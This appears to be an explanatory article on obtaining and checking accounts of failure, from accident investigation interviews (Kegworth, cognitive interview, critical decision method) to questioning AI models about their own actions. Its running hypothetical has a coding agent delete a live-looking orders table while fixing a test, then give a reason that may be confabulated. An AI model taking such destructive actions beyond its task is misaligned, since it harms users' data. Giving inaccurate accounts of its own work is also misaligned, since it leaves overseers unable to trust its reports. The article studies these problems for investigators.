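# Accounts of failure from human operators and AI models: how to obtain, test and corroborate them

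## What an operator or a model can report about its own failure

A self-account is what a person or an AI model says about their own part in a failure. Accident investigators collect self-accounts from operators, the pilots, controllers, drivers, nurses or engineers who were working a system when it went wrong. Now that AI models write software and do other work, their users and developers question them in much the same way. The most important question is usually "why did you do that?" People and models both answer it fluently, but their answers can be wrong even when they don't intend to deceive.

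### Four claims in one answer

On the evening of 8 January 1989, a British Midland Boeing 737 was climbing out of London towards Belfast when a fan blade broke in its left engine. The pilots felt heavy vibration and smelt burning. The commander asked which engine was causing the trouble, and the first officer replied, "It's the le... it's the right one." The commander told him to throttle it back, and he closed the throttle of the right engine, which was running normally. The shuddering stopped. The crew shut that engine down about two minutes after the trouble began, and the damaged left engine lost power on the approach to East Midlands Airport. The aircraft crashed beside the M1 motorway near Kegworth, and 47 passengers died. Trimble (1990), the inspector in charge, compared the pilots' recollections with the flight recorders in *Report on the accident to Boeing 737-400 G-OBME near Kegworth,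 Leicestershire*.

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent, an AI model that writes and runs software with little supervision, to repair a failing test. The agent deletes a table of customer orders, and the developer asks why. It replies that it deleted the table because it saw that the table was empty and took it for a leftover from testing, and that it would have stopped if the instructions had mentioned live data.

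That reply contains four types of claim. The *event claim*, about what happened, is that the agent deleted the table. The *noticing claim*, about what the agent noticed before acting, is that the table looked empty. The *reason claim*, about why it acted, is that it thought the table was a leftover. The *counterfactual claim*, about what would have changed the action, is that a mention of live data would have stopped it. A log of commands settles whether the agent deleted the table and may show whether it ever looked inside, but it provides much less evidence of the agent's reason.

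The Kegworth accounts can also be divided into events, observations and reasons. The recorders established the events, including the 19 seconds between the first vibration and the order to throttle back. The commander remembered seeing and smelling smoke, while the first officer remembered only a strong smell of burning. The commander explained that he thought the smoke was coming forward from the passenger cabin, which, given his understanding of the air conditioning, suggested a problem with the right engine. The first officer could not recall what he had seen on the engine instruments, so Trimble could not determine why he picked the wrong engine. He may have found the display hard to read, or he may have looked at it during a six-second lull between surges.

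One contributing factor Trimble lists is that nobody told the pilots about the flames three cabin attendants had seen at the left engine. A pilot could say whether he thought the news would have changed his decision, but this would be an opinion rather than a memory, because he never received it.

The commander's account shows how an operator can report an observation accurately but misjudge its cause. He remembered no vibration after the right throttle closed, and the recorded movements of the aircraft did settle at that moment. According to the FAA's *BMI Findings* (2022), the left engine had recovered from its stalls after the crew disengaged the automatic throttle, while the right engine was running down. The shuddering eased, which wrongly convinced the commander that he had found the faulty engine.

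### Why sincere people misreport their reasons

The classic evidence on people's claims about their reasons comes from *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977). In one study, presented as a consumer survey, 52 passers-by examined four identical pairs of nylon stockings, said which was the best quality, and explained their choice. They preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one, yet nobody mentioned position as a reason. When the interviewer asked directly whether position had mattered, virtually everyone denied it.

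In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words and then did a word-association task. Learning the pair "ocean-moon", for instance, made a student more likely to answer "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. Across eight such cues, the rate of the expected answer doubled from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never gave the pairs as a reason for their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it.

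Nisbett and Wilson argue that people answer a why-question from a general theory of what causes what, and may never consult a memory of their own thinking. If the real cause was conspicuous and plausible, their answer will be right, but only by luck. The strongest evidence Nisbett and Wilson offer is an experiment in which 152 students read a scene from a novel, some of them in a version without a passage about a baby's messy crib. Removing the passage made no detectable difference to the scene's emotional impact. Yet 86% of the students who had read the passage said it increased the impact, and students who had not read it predicted nearly the same pattern of effects. When people who never had an experience give the same explanation as people who did, the explanation probably doesn't come from the experience. An investigator therefore can't treat an explanation's plausibility as a sign that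 it is true, since a guess would be plausible too.

The studies have weak points, several of which Nisbett and Wilson conceded. They chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong. Some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish, and a person who named some other cause may have been partly right. *Stranger than Fiction*, a philosophical paper on everyday confabulation, suggests two other explanations. Position may have made one pair look brighter, so "it was the brightest" was the shopper's real reason, though it was based on a false belief. Or the shopper may have heard "why?" as a request to justify the choice and never tried to explain it. People questioned after an accident must often misunderstand "why?" in the same way.

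The stockings result also holds only for the group, since nobody can tell which shoppers were swayed by the stockings' position. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) found a way to identify individual cases. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. On three of the 15 trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the face they had just rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed 46 of the 354 swaps (13%) at the time. Counting every form of detection, including suspicions reported in a later interview, they detected at most 26%. Unlimited time and dissimilar faces increased detection only a little.

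Johansson and colleagues called the effect choice blindness. Some participants justified their choice by features found only in the face they had rejected, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde. This is confabulation, a false or unfounded explanation that the speaker believes. A few gave reasons that fitted only their original choice, praising a smile when the face in front of them was solemn. Raters who did not know which reports followed a swap found no difference in emotion, detail or certainty between those reports and the others.

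Wu (2026) repeated the swap with text in *Aligning to Illusions*. Fifty people compared pairs of chatbot answers and missed 91% of 200 swaps. These experiments don't give an error rate for cockpits, where the stakes are high and the training is long. But interviewers tend to judge reports by their confidence and detail, and in the face experiment neither distinguished true reports from false ones.

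### What people can report accurately

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, replied that inaccurate reports were largely the fault of the questions. In their model, a person can report what they are attending to while it is still in short-term memory. Some of that material passes into long-term memory, and a good cue may bring it back later. A question about anything else forces the person to infer an answer, and the errors come from these inferences.

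The model predicts that questions will fail when the answer isn't in the person's memory. A practised skill runs without leaving its intermediate steps in memory, so an expert may have less to report than a novice. "Why did you do more of this than other people?" requires a comparison the person never made. "What would you have done if...?" cannot be answered from memory. When a question is about something people attended to, what they say can match what they do very closely. In a 1963 card-sorting experiment that Ericsson and Simon cite, participants put the card where they had said they would on all but 11 of 34,408 trials.

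The two camps also interpret one experiment differently. In 1931 the psychologist Norman Maier asked people to tie together two hanging cords that were too far apart to reach at once. When they were stuck, he casually set one cord swinging, and they typically thought of making a pendulum within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third mentioned the hint afterwards. Ericsson and Simon point out that everyone who described the solution as coming in several steps did mention it. Those who left it out said the idea had come all at once, so on this account they had no intermediate step to remember. Another of Maier's results is harder for this account to explain. Before swinging the cord, he gave some participants a useless hint, and all of them credited it with the solution and denied that the swinging cord had helped.

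Researchers mostly agree that people can report what they noticed. Even Nisbett and Wilson granted that people know the focus of their attention, their sensations and their plans. *Testing the construct validity of competing measurement approaches to probed mind-wandering reports* defends research that asks people about their passing thoughts in the same way. It argues that frequent errors about why people did something do not imply frequent errors about what they thought or did. The practical advice is to ask early, about the specific occasion, and without supplying the answer. A "yes" to "did you check the vibration gauge?" is weaker evidence than an unprompted mention of the gauge. Silence about the gauge is even weaker evidence about whether the operator checked it, because people leave out much of what they noticed.

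Claims about reasons may deserve more credit than Nisbett and Wilson gave them. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) reports five studies with 1,144 participants in all. Participants made 100 choices between homes to rent or films to watch, each described by nine attributes, and then reported how heavily they had weighted each attribute. The researchers compared these reports with the weights that best fitted the actual choices. The correlation averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes and 0.57 for films. Participants were also more accurate about themselves than observers who had seen all their choices, which suggests that they were doing more than guessing from their own behaviour. They were much less accurate about how they had combined the attributes.

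These conditions were favourable because the relevant factors appeared on a screen a hundred times. An engineer who spent an afternoon weighing two repair plans is in a similar position, unlike a first officer who has a few seconds to work out which engine is failing.

### What a language model answers from

A language model is a program that produces text one small piece at a time. Its weights and its context determine what it is likely to write next. The weights are billions of numbers adjusted during training, and they normally stay fixed while people use the model. The context is the text it is processing at that moment: instructions, earlier messages, documents, and whatever it has written so far. Software usually picks each piece with some randomness, so the same context can lead to different answers.

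Many models write a chain of thought, which is working text that comes before an answer or action. A model can also write a tool call, a request in a fixed format that the surrounding software carries out, such as running a test or deleting a file. The software then adds the result to the context. An agent is a model that works through many such steps towards a goal. Each separate session is a run, and its transcript is the stored record of its instructions, chain of thought, tool calls and results. Runs of one model share weights, but information from one run reaches another only if a person or program passes it on as text or files.

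When the developer asks the coding agent "why did you do that?", the information available to the model depends on the session. In the original session, it has the transcript in its context, although software often trims or summarises long sessions to fit. In a new session, it has only what the developer pastes in, though it will probably still write "I" when describing the earlier actions.

An experiment in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) tested whether a model could report a choice it had been told to make secretly. The experimenters showed the model ten numbered options and told it to pick one without revealing it. A person would then have a number in mind, but the model had not settled on one: every run that reached this point had the same transcript and therefore the same internal state, yet the later answers spread across the ten options. When the experimenters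 wrote a particular secret choice into the context, the model gave that choice about 99.9% of its answer probability. Similarly, the model explained whichever option it had named, and when a choice and a reason were already in the context, it recovered the reason. The experiment leaves open whether models can hold a hidden choice in other circumstances, but it suggests that investigators first check whether the stated reason appears anywhere in the transcript before the action.

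A model may not use the record well even when it is in context. Wu also ran a choice-blindness test on fifteen models, most of them much less capable than those of late 2026. Each model picked the better of two answers and explained why, and the experimenter then calmly thanked it for preferring the other one. Nine models accepted the false statement in at most 1.5% of trials, and the other six accepted it in 4.1% to 33%. Wu then repeated the test with the model's first reply reduced to a label, without the reasoning. Four models accepted the false statement significantly more often (DeepSeek-R1 went from 1.5% to 51.7%), while six still rejected it almost every time.

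Kumaran and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, found that a model tended to stick to an earlier answer it could see in its prompt. The tendency disappeared when they told it that a different model had written the answer. When an investigator pastes in a transcript, the model's account may therefore depend on whether the investigator says "you did this" or "another agent did this".

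### Which differences matter to an investigator

A person's memory of an event changes with time, with talk and with the interview itself, so investigators can't repeat a pilot's first interview with the memory as it was before. People's attitudes can shift too. *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, a review of research on consciousness, describes an experiment in which researchers secretly switched people's answers to a moral survey and produced a lasting change in their attitudes.

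A model answers from whatever text is in its context, so if the developer has kept the transcript and still has the same weights, an investigator can restore the moment after the failure and ask the question fifty times in fifty wordings, with no answer affecting the next. If the model gives six different reasons from the same starting point, none of them deserves much weight. This method depends on knowing exactly what was in the model's context when it acted and when it answered, just as an investigator interviewing a pilot needs to know whom he has spoken to and what he has read since the accident.

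A pilot who was present at a failure may have evidence that the recorders lack. Investigators of the Kegworth crash learned of a smell of burning because people told them about it, as no recorder on the aircraft could register a smell. A model in a new session has no such private evidence about the failed run. It is reading a log that the investigator can read too, so its account is best treated as one reader's interpretation. Experiments are needed to show whether a model still in its original session can report anything about the computation behind its own words.

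The contrast is greatest for counterfactual claims. The developer can test such a claim by adding a line about live data to the agent's instructions and running it again, but nobody can put the same two pilots back into that climb, unaware of what is coming, and tell them about the flames.

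## Interviewing an operator with the cognitive interview

The cognitive interview is a procedure for helping an operator remember the minutes before a failure without suggesting the answers. The psychologists Ronald Fisher and Edward Geiselman devised it in the early 1980s for police officers questioning willing witnesses, and accident investigators later took it up. In *Q & A with Ron Fisher, Ph.D*, published by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), Fisher traced the idea to friends who phoned to ask whether they had left something at his apartment. They never had, but his questions helped them remember where they had left it.

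*Evaluation and Field Implementation of the Cognitive Interview* (Fisher and Geiselman, 1988) starts from two findings of memory research. A cue works better the more it has in common with the stored memory, and a different cue may bring back a detail that the first did not. An operator who says "I don't remember" may therefore still recall the detail if asked a different question.

Experienced interviewers often work against both principles. Fisher and Geiselman analysed 11 taped interviews by eight Miami robbery detectives. A typical interview contained three open questions and 26 short-answer questions. The detectives typically interrupted the answer to an open question after 7.5 seconds, and no witness finished a first account uninterrupted. None of the six detectives they spoke to afterwards had been trained to help a willing witness remember.

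### The steps in order

The interviewer first builds rapport by asking how the person is and starting with easy questions, because searching memory takes concentration and a frightened person has less of it. Operators have more to fear than bystanders. Braithwaite (2018), in *10 helpful tips for the most effective accident witness interviewing*, warns that even the word "investigator" can frighten someone who thinks they may have done something wrong. The interviewer also explains at this stage what legal protection the statement has.

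Next the interviewer gives the witness control of the conversation. *Adapting the Cognitive Interview for Victims of Sexual Assault* (Fisher, Hopper and colleagues, 2026) suggests telling the witness "you know what happened, and I don't", and explaining that the witness will therefore do most of the talking. Witnesses who expect a string of short questions wait passively for the next one and search their memories only superficially. The interviewer also asks the witness to report everything, including details that seem trivial, and not to guess.

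The third step is to reinstate the context. Before describing anything, the witness silently pictures the place and recalls what they were feeling and thinking. This context is part of the stored memory, so recalling it helps cue the rest. Fisher and Geiselman hold that the witness does not need to return to the scene, since picturing it is enough. Only one of the 11 interviews in Miami included a serious attempt to reinstate the context.

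The witness then gives a free account from start to finish, and the interviewer doesn't interrupt. In an earlier study by the same group, about 35% of the correct statements in an interview came from this first narrative. An interruption breaks the witness's concentration, and after several of them the witness learns to keep answers short. The interviewer notes any questions and asks them later. When the witness stops, the interviewer stays silent for about five seconds, and the witness often says more.

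The interviewer then asks questions, in an order that should depend on what the witness is picturing. A pilot describing the engine instruments has an image of the panel in mind, so the interviewer asks everything about the panel before moving to the radio. Jumping between things seen and things heard reduced recall by up to 19% in one experiment that Fisher and Geiselman cite. The interviewer begins each topic with an open question, then uses short factual ones to fill the remaining gaps. If the witness offers an impression, such as "the aircraft felt wrong", the interviewer asks what they saw, heard or felt that gave that impression.

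The witness then recounts the event again in a different way, to recall details that the first account missed. The original instructions were to tell it backwards or from the middle, and to describe it from the position of someone else who was there. For example, a witness who can't say whether a robber wore jewellery may remember a necklace when describing his shirt.

Finally, the interviewer reads the account back to check the notes and give the witness one more chance to remember. The interviewer should end the conversation in a way that leaves the witness willing to call later, because the witness may remember more in the following days.

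### What practitioners leave out

In *Cognitive Interviewing*, training slides from the Australian Transport Safety Bureau, Godley and Walker (2023) call a second and third recall very important and note that interviewers often leave them out. Lack of time is one likely reason. In one of Fisher and Geiselman's laboratory tests, the questions about a four-minute film took an average of 38 minutes.

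More seriously, the instruction to change perspective invites guessing. When Fisher and Geiselman's group tried the interview on children aged 7 to 12, the children invented 51 details, and 31 of them could be traced to this instruction. The children had reported what they supposed another person would have seen. Fisher and Geiselman withdrew the instruction for children and kept it for adults. It would be a poor choice for most operators too. A first officer asked what the captain could see has to infer the answer, and Ericsson and Simon blamed inferences of this kind for most inaccurate reports.

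Some current versions omit the instructions to recall events in reverse order and from a changed perspective. Memon (2023), in *Interviewing to elicit best evidence*, a presentation to Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch, lists neither among the main phases. In Godley and Walker's version, the operator still recalls the same few minutes repeatedly, but in a different way each time: once for what they were doing, once for what people said, once for what they were thinking, and once with a chart or model.

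### A leading question and its replacement

An investigator might want to know whether a nurse heard an alarm when she set an infusion pump to ten times the intended rate. A leading question would be "Was the alarm sounding when you changed the rate?" The nurse knows that these pumps sound an alarm at high rates, and she might answer, "Yes, I think so." Her answer could come from memory, from her knowledge of pumps or from the question, and the investigator could not tell which.

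She has already described standing at the pump, so the investigator can ask an open question instead: "Go back to when you were standing at the pump. What could you hear?" She may answer that something was beeping, but that the monitor at the next bed had been beeping all morning. She mentioned the beeping and the monitor without being prompted about either, and her answer suggests how she could have heard an alarm without reacting to it. The investigator can then ask her to describe the sound. If it still matters after that, the investigator can ask which machine it came from. The pump's log may show whether its alarm sounded, but not what she thought the sound was.

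Fisher and Geiselman measured how much an earlier question can influence a later answer. They recruited 42 students for an experiment on improving memory, and two men interrupted it and took away the projector. Two days later, a written question mentioned a detail such as the colour of a backpack, sometimes correctly and sometimes not. When students were then asked directly about the detail, an average of 60% answered correctly if the earlier question had contained the right detail, and 10% if it had contained a wrong one. The difference between these rates was 60 percentage points for students given ordinary instructions and 40 for those who had first received the cognitive instructions, so the method reduced the earlier question's influence but left most of it.

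### How much more people remember, and how much of it is wrong

*Field Test of the Cognitive Interview* (Fisher, Geiselman and Amador, 1989) reports the best-known trial, which used real crimes in Miami. Seven robbery detectives completed four hours of group training and received comments on a practice interview, while six others had no training. The seven obtained an average of 26.8 facts per interview before training and 39.6 afterwards. This was an increase of 47%, and 63% more than the untrained detectives' average of 24.2. The one trained detective who barely improved was the only one who hadn't followed the procedure.

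Nobody had a recording of the robberies, so the researchers checked statements against other sources, chiefly other victims and witnesses. Of the statements that could be checked, these sources supported 93.0% from interviews before training and 94.5% from interviews after it. The similar rates are reassuring, but the researchers could check only eight of the later interviews, and two witnesses can make the same mistake. The trial was also small, and the researchers formed the groups partly on a commander's advice rather than at random.

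Later field studies mostly found the same thing. Fisher, Hopper and colleagues describe an English trial by Clifford and George (1996), which randomly assigned 28 police officers to four groups. Those trained in the cognitive interview asked more open questions and collected considerably more detail. Those who learned it together with a second method did not improve, which suggests that the training can easily fail. In Israel, Ashkenazi and Fisher (2022) examined the records of 60 victims and witnesses of terrorist attacks whom security officers had already interviewed competently. A second interview of the same standard type added about 12 new details on average, and a cognitive interview added about 42. Two senior investigators, who did not know which method had produced which details, also rated those from the cognitive interviews as more useful.

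Laboratory studies can count errors because the experimenters know what the witnesses saw. In *The cognitive interview: A meta-analysis*, Köhnken and colleagues (1999) pooled 42 studies with nearly 2,500 interviewees. The cognitive interview raised the number of correct details by 0.87 standard deviations, a large effect, and the number of incorrect details by 0.28, a small one. About 85% of the details from cognitive interviews were correct, compared with 82% from the comparison interviews. Memon, Meissner and Fraser (2010) covered 46 published studies with 2,887 participants and reached a similar result, which Memon summarises as a large increase in correct details and a small increase in incorrect ones.

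A longer account can contain more mistakes even if its accuracy rate stays the same. In Fisher and Geiselman's laboratory comparison of the revised interview with their original version, the revised version produced about 18 more correct statements per witness and about three more that were wrong or invented. They concluded that it did not increase errors, but a study with only 16 witnesses was unlikely to detect so small a rise. For an investigator, the extra detail is usually worth the extra errors, provided that someone checks each important detail individually, because an account that is 85% accurate can still be wrong about one of them, such as the position of a switch.

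There is less evidence that the cognitive interview works for operators than for bystanders. Most laboratory witnesses calmly watched a film, and the field studies involved victims and witnesses, who usually had no reason to protect themselves. The trials scored reported facts about people, objects and actions, so they support using the method to find out what happened and what the operator noticed, but they don't show that it makes an operator's stated reasons more accurate.

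### Adapting the interview to accidents

Fisher taught the NTSB's one-day course, *Cognitive Interviewing for Accident Investigators*, in 2009. It covered witnesses and people involved in accidents, errors of perception, and the practicalities of interviewing after a crash. A later online version added a second day for practice. The NTSB closed its training centre in January 2023 and no longer trains outsiders. The Australian bureau uses the cognitive interview for all its interviews, according to Godley and Walker. Their script for someone involved in an accident is shorter than the one for eyewitnesses. The interviewer gives the person a moment to think back to the situation, then asks for the sequence of events as they perceived it, starting wherever seems relevant.

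The first interview is best held as soon as the operator is fit for it, because people forget most soon after an event and hear more about it every day. The operator may already have given several accounts by then. *The Self-Administered Witness Interview Tool (SAW-IT)* (MacLean, Gabbert and Hope, 2019) describes how a train driver who misses a signal may give an account by phone, in a written report at the end of the shift, in a first interview within 24 hours, and in a full interview within a week or later. The investigator should obtain the earlier accounts and find out what questions prompted them.

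Investigators interview people one at a time because, in a group, one person can influence the others, as SKYbrary's aviation safety reference *Accident Investigation Techniques* (2025) explains. By then, though, the people involved have often already talked to each other. AIPA, the Australian pilots' union, advises crews to hold a factual debrief together after an accident, to limit speculation, and to get medical clearance before any interview. This is sensible care for shaken people, but if two pilots later agree about a warning light, they may have come to agree during the debrief. The investigator has to ask who attended it and what they discussed.

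Separate accounts will disagree, and the disagreement is useful because it shows how uncertain the observation is. After an Airbus A300 crashed in New York in November 2001, investigators collected 354 eyewitness reports. Godley and Walker report that 56% of the witnesses described a fire and 22% said there was none. If the witnesses had discussed the crash as a group, they might have settled on a single confident story that hid this uncertainty.

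*Interviewing Tips*, a fact sheet from the oil and gas group HPOG, suggests that some inquiries should start with the people furthest from the event, so that the investigator knows what to ask those closest to it. Fisher and Geiselman, however, advise treating each interview as if it were the first source of information, because an interviewer with a theory tends to look for confirmation. A workable compromise is to keep what others have said out of the free account and use it only to choose topics for the later questions.

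Drawings help with things that are hard to put into words, such as distances, directions of movement and who stood where. A cockpit mock-up or simulator provides more cues, because the pilot can reach for the controls while talking. But it also displays every instrument, and a pilot who sees a gauge may conclude that they must have checked it. The interviewer should therefore get the free account first, and note which details the pilot reported only in the mock-up.

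The same order applies to recorder data, but with more caution. Godley and Walker warn that crew debriefings, media reports and leading questions can all alter a memory, and that people can't tell the additions from what they originally saw. A pilot who has heard the cockpit recording can no longer give an account that is independent of it. The NTSB's *Cockpit Voice Recorder Handbook for Aviation Accident Investigations* (2019) bars the accident crew from the group that transcribes the recording, and deals separately with crew review of it. An interviewer can record the pilot's complete account from memory, then show the data and ask what else the pilot remembers. The data is a strong memory cue, so withholding it entirely would be a waste, but anything the pilot adds after seeing it belongs in a separate part of the record.

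### Written versions

After a large accident, there may be more witnesses than interviewers. Gabbert, Hope and Fisher (2009) turned the cognitive interview into a booklet, the Self-Administered Interview, which guides witnesses to recall the context, write a free account and draw a sketch on their own. MacLean and colleagues cite a 2017 review of 15 studies in which the booklet raised the number of correct details by 1.20 standard deviations. People who had completed the booklet also remembered more in a later interview.

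MacLean and colleagues adapted the booklet for workplaces, adding a checklist of equipment, procedures and conditions after the free account. They showed students a 78-second film of a forklift accident at a blind corner in a timber yard, in which at least one of two pedestrians was hurt. Each student then read a file describing the driver's safety record as clean or poor, and reported the event on the new form or on a conventional one-page form. Students who used the new form reported significantly more correct details, but also more opinions, which an investigator would need to separate from the observations. Accuracy averaged 86% and did not differ significantly between the forms.

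The file had no significant effect on how many details the students got right, but it changed whom they blamed. Although all the students had watched the same film, those who had read that the driver had a poor record assigned 47% of the cause to the driver and 18% to the pedestrians, compared with 27% and 33% among those who had read that the record was clean. The researchers excluded 49 of the 153 students for misjudging the driver's record, but the significant results held when the analysis included all 153, grouped by how safe they thought the driver was. Too few students remained after the exclusions to test whether the longer form reduced the bias.

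In a real workplace, colleagues often know the driver's reputation before the accident, and no form can remove that knowledge. An investigator can avoid adding to it by keeping personnel files from witnesses until they have given their accounts, and can ask what they already knew or had heard about the people involved.

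## Reconstructing decisions with the critical decision method

The critical decision method is an interview that goes through one incident several times to recover the cues, goals and options behind each decision. An operator can give a full account of what happened and mention few of these. Like the cognitive interview, the method starts with an uninterrupted account, but most of the later questions are about the operator's judgement.

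### Where the method came from

The critical decision method grew out of the critical incident technique, which the psychologist John Flanagan described in 1954. Flanagan studied jobs by collecting accounts of specific incidents at work. His technique records what people were trying to do and what they did (Brown, Power and Gore, 2024, *Cognitive Task Analysis*). The newer method uses the incident to explore the thinking behind those actions.

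In research for the US Army in 1985, the psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues were studying how experienced people make decisions in seconds. They rode along on a few fire calls, but serious fires were too rare to justify keeping observers on standby, so they turned to interviews. *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco, 1988) reports on 26 fire officers, with an average of 23 years' experience, who described 32 incidents.

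The officers rarely described making choices, although the researchers had expected to hear about difficult ones. They had deliberately compared options at only 18 of the 156 decision points in the incidents, meaning moments when the officer could have acted differently. At 127, they had recognised a familiar type of situation and taken the action that usually went with it. Klein and his colleagues called this recognition-primed decision making.

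Given this finding, investigators should avoid questions like "Why did you choose the front door over the back?", which assume that the officer compared the two. An officer who never thought of the back door can still produce a good reason for rejecting it. Investigators using the method therefore ask what the officer noticed and wanted at that moment, and treat "I didn't consider anything else" as a normal answer.

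### The four passes

In *A Qualitative Exploration of Critical Incidents*, Plant and Stanton list four phases of the critical decision method: identifying the incident, constructing a timeline, asking "deepening" questions about it, and asking "what if" questions.

In research, the interviewer looks for a recent, non-routine incident in which experience mattered. Klein and MacGregor (1988), in *Knowledge Elicitation of Recognition-Primed Decision Making*, preferred incidents from the previous three months, but 11 of the 32 fireground incidents were more than three years old. They considered mistakes especially informative. After an accident, the incident is already chosen, so the investigator decides only where the account should begin and end. The operator then tells the whole story, with as few interruptions as possible.

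On the second pass, the interviewer and operator put the events in order, estimate how long each one took, and note what information the operator had at each point. Under the fireground guide, interviewers settle for relative times if the officer can't give clock times, and they check details against incident reports where possible. Klein and MacGregor almost always had to let people draw a map as well. In the shortened version in Hoffman's *Protocols for Cognitive Task Analysis* (2005), the interviewer then goes back over the timeline and asks the operator for corrections and additions.

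The third pass goes through the decision points one at a time. The questions below paraphrase and adapt those in Klein and MacGregor's guide and in Plant and Stanton's interviews with helicopter pilots.

| Probe | Typical question | What it is meant to recover |
|---|---|---|
| Cues | What could you see, hear or smell at this point? | The signs that shaped the operator's view of the situation |
| Goals | What were you trying to achieve? | The aim at that moment, and any change of aim |
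| Expectations | What did you think would happen next? | How the operator thought the situation worked |
| Options | What else did you consider? | The alternatives the operator had in mind |
| Basis | How did you settle on this action? | A rule, a comparison or the recognition of a familiar situation |
| Experience | What training or earlier case helped you? | Knowledge that a beginner would lack |
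| Missing information | What did you need to know but didn't? | Gaps the operator was aware of |
| Time pressure | How urgent was it, and how long did you take? | Whether there was time to compare options |

The probe about expectations can reveal why an operator reacted to something that did not happen. At a fire in a plastics factory, a commander had his crew spray water at the apparent source of the smoke. He expected the smoke to turn whitish within 30 to 60 seconds if the water was hitting the heart of the fire. When it didn't, he concluded that the fire was burning further inside. An interviewer who asked only what he saw might have learned about the smoke but not the change he had expected.

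The interviewer uses the probe about goals to find moments when the operator's aim changed. Another commander was trying to put out a fire in an apartment building's laundry chute when he saw smoke coming from the eaves. He realised that the fire had reached the top floor and spread along the ceiling, so he called for more crews and switched to searching for residents. The interviewer records the smoke together with the change of goal, because orders that made sense before the commander saw the smoke would have been wrong afterwards.

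Plant and Stanton note that an interviewer who is short of time can ask the probes once about the whole incident. This is risky in an accident inquiry, which often depends on whether the operator knew something before acting or learned it only afterwards.

In the last pass, the interviewer asks what might have happened if the operator had acted differently, or what a less experienced person would have done. The answers help show what the operator expected and why the action seemed necessary, but like any counterfactual claim by an operator, they are opinions rather than memories.

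### One rescue through all four passes

One of the fireground incidents was the rescue of a semi-conscious woman who had jumped from a highway overpass and was hanging on the metal supports of a sign. Klein and colleagues published the case as a narrative rather than a transcript, but it contains material for every pass.

The rescue was a good choice of incident for the first pass. The fireground guide suggests choosing incidents that involved a risk to life, unusual methods or mistakes, and the rescue involved all three.

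The timeline begins with the commander's arrival. Two of his crew had already climbed onto the supports and were holding the woman's arms and legs. Less than a minute later he called for a ladder belt, which firefighters wear to clip themselves to a ladder. Once the belt was on her, the crew tried to add a strap so they could lift her. Meanwhile, a ladder truck sent to block the traffic below had raised its ladder. The woman started to roll off the support, the crew on the ladder said they were ready to catch her, and the commander ordered his men to guide her down. She slipped through the belt and fell into the ladder crew's arms.

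In the third pass, the interviewer asks about the commander's first goal, which was to give the woman firm support, and about how he chose the equipment. The table lists the options in the order he thought of them. Its last column lists evidence outside his account that an investigator could look for.

| Option | Cues and reasons | Choice | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kingsley harness, the standard equipment | It fastens at the front and she was face down. Turning her would endanger her and the crew, and fastening it from behind would strain her back | Rejected | Tests the next day confirmed the strain on the back |
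| Howd strap, also standard | It attaches from the front too | Rejected | The design of the strap |
| Howd strap used in a new way | He could think of no method simple enough to guide the crew through | Rejected | None |
| Ladder belt | It attaches easily from behind with one buckle, and a rope could tie it to the crew above | Ordered | The crew who received the order |
| Lowering her to the ladder crew | She was rolling off, and the crew below were ready | Ordered | Both crews |
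| Rope tied to her wrists | He thought of it only after the rescue | Not considered | None |

The commander considered and rejected the first four options one at a time. None of the reasons he gave for choosing the belt concerned its size. Ladder belts fit over a firefighter's heavy coat, and the woman was slender. An investigator would therefore ask what he had noticed about her build and whether he had ever seen anyone wear the belt without a coat.

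The rope belongs to the "what if" pass because the interviewee realised only later that he should have used one. It was a simpler solution, but crews no longer thought of ropes as a main rescue tool. If the interviewer listed the rope among the options considered at the time, readers would wrongly conclude that the interviewee had thought of it and rejected it.

The tests confirmed that the commander was right about the harness, but they could not show that he had thought about her back while he was on the overpass. He could have thought of it afterwards. Testimony from a colleague who heard him mention it at the time would be better evidence that it was one of his reasons.

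### How reliable the results are

Klein and colleagues did not formally measure whether different researchers would analyse an interview in the same way. Coding each of the 32 incidents took three to seven hours, so they instead had colleagues read and criticise each analysis. They describe the identification of decision points as "largely inferential". Wong (2003), in *Critical Decision Method data analysis*, says the two key publications on the method don't explain well how to analyse interview data, and proposes an alternative.

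In earlier work, Plant and Stanton divided interviews into segments of a sentence or less and classified each as being about the pilot's knowledge, the pilot's actions or information from outside. Different coders agreed on 86% of the classifications, and a coder who repeated the work within four weeks agreed with the first attempt on 83%. Plant and Stanton later interviewed 20 helicopter pilots and divided the three categories into 33 narrower ones. Three coders classified 216 segments, and their agreement with the lead author averaged 85% for knowledge, 82% for actions and 80% for outside information.

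These percentages are respectable, but they include agreement by chance, which would be about a third for coders picking among three categories at random. They also measure only whether coders classify the same words in the same way. Coders can all agree that a pilot cited a warning light as his reason, even if he never noticed the light.

A more demanding test is to interview the same operator again and check whether they report the same cues and options. The fireground study doesn't provide this test, because the three officers who gave two interviews described a different incident each time. Investigators can have a second interviewer, who hasn't seen the first one's notes, build a new timeline with the operator. A cue that appears in only one interview needs support from other evidence, and even when a cue appears in both, the operator may be remembering the first interview rather than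 the event.

### Can anyone check the expert's reasons?

The main objection to the method is that an articulate expert, asked repeatedly for cues and reasons, will give a tidy rationale that nobody can check. Klein and MacGregor cite Nisbett and Wilson on this danger, but only to criticize a rival method in which people think aloud while solving a problem. The danger is at least as great in an interview held months after the decision.

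Klein and colleagues reply that they never assumed officers had direct access to their own thinking. They treat the accounts as a source of hypotheses to be tested in the usual ways. They also tried to work against their own theory by having interviewers look first for rules and deliberate comparisons, and ask about other ways of deciding only when they found none. If the officers had been saying what the interviewers seemed to want to hear, they should have reported more comparisons.

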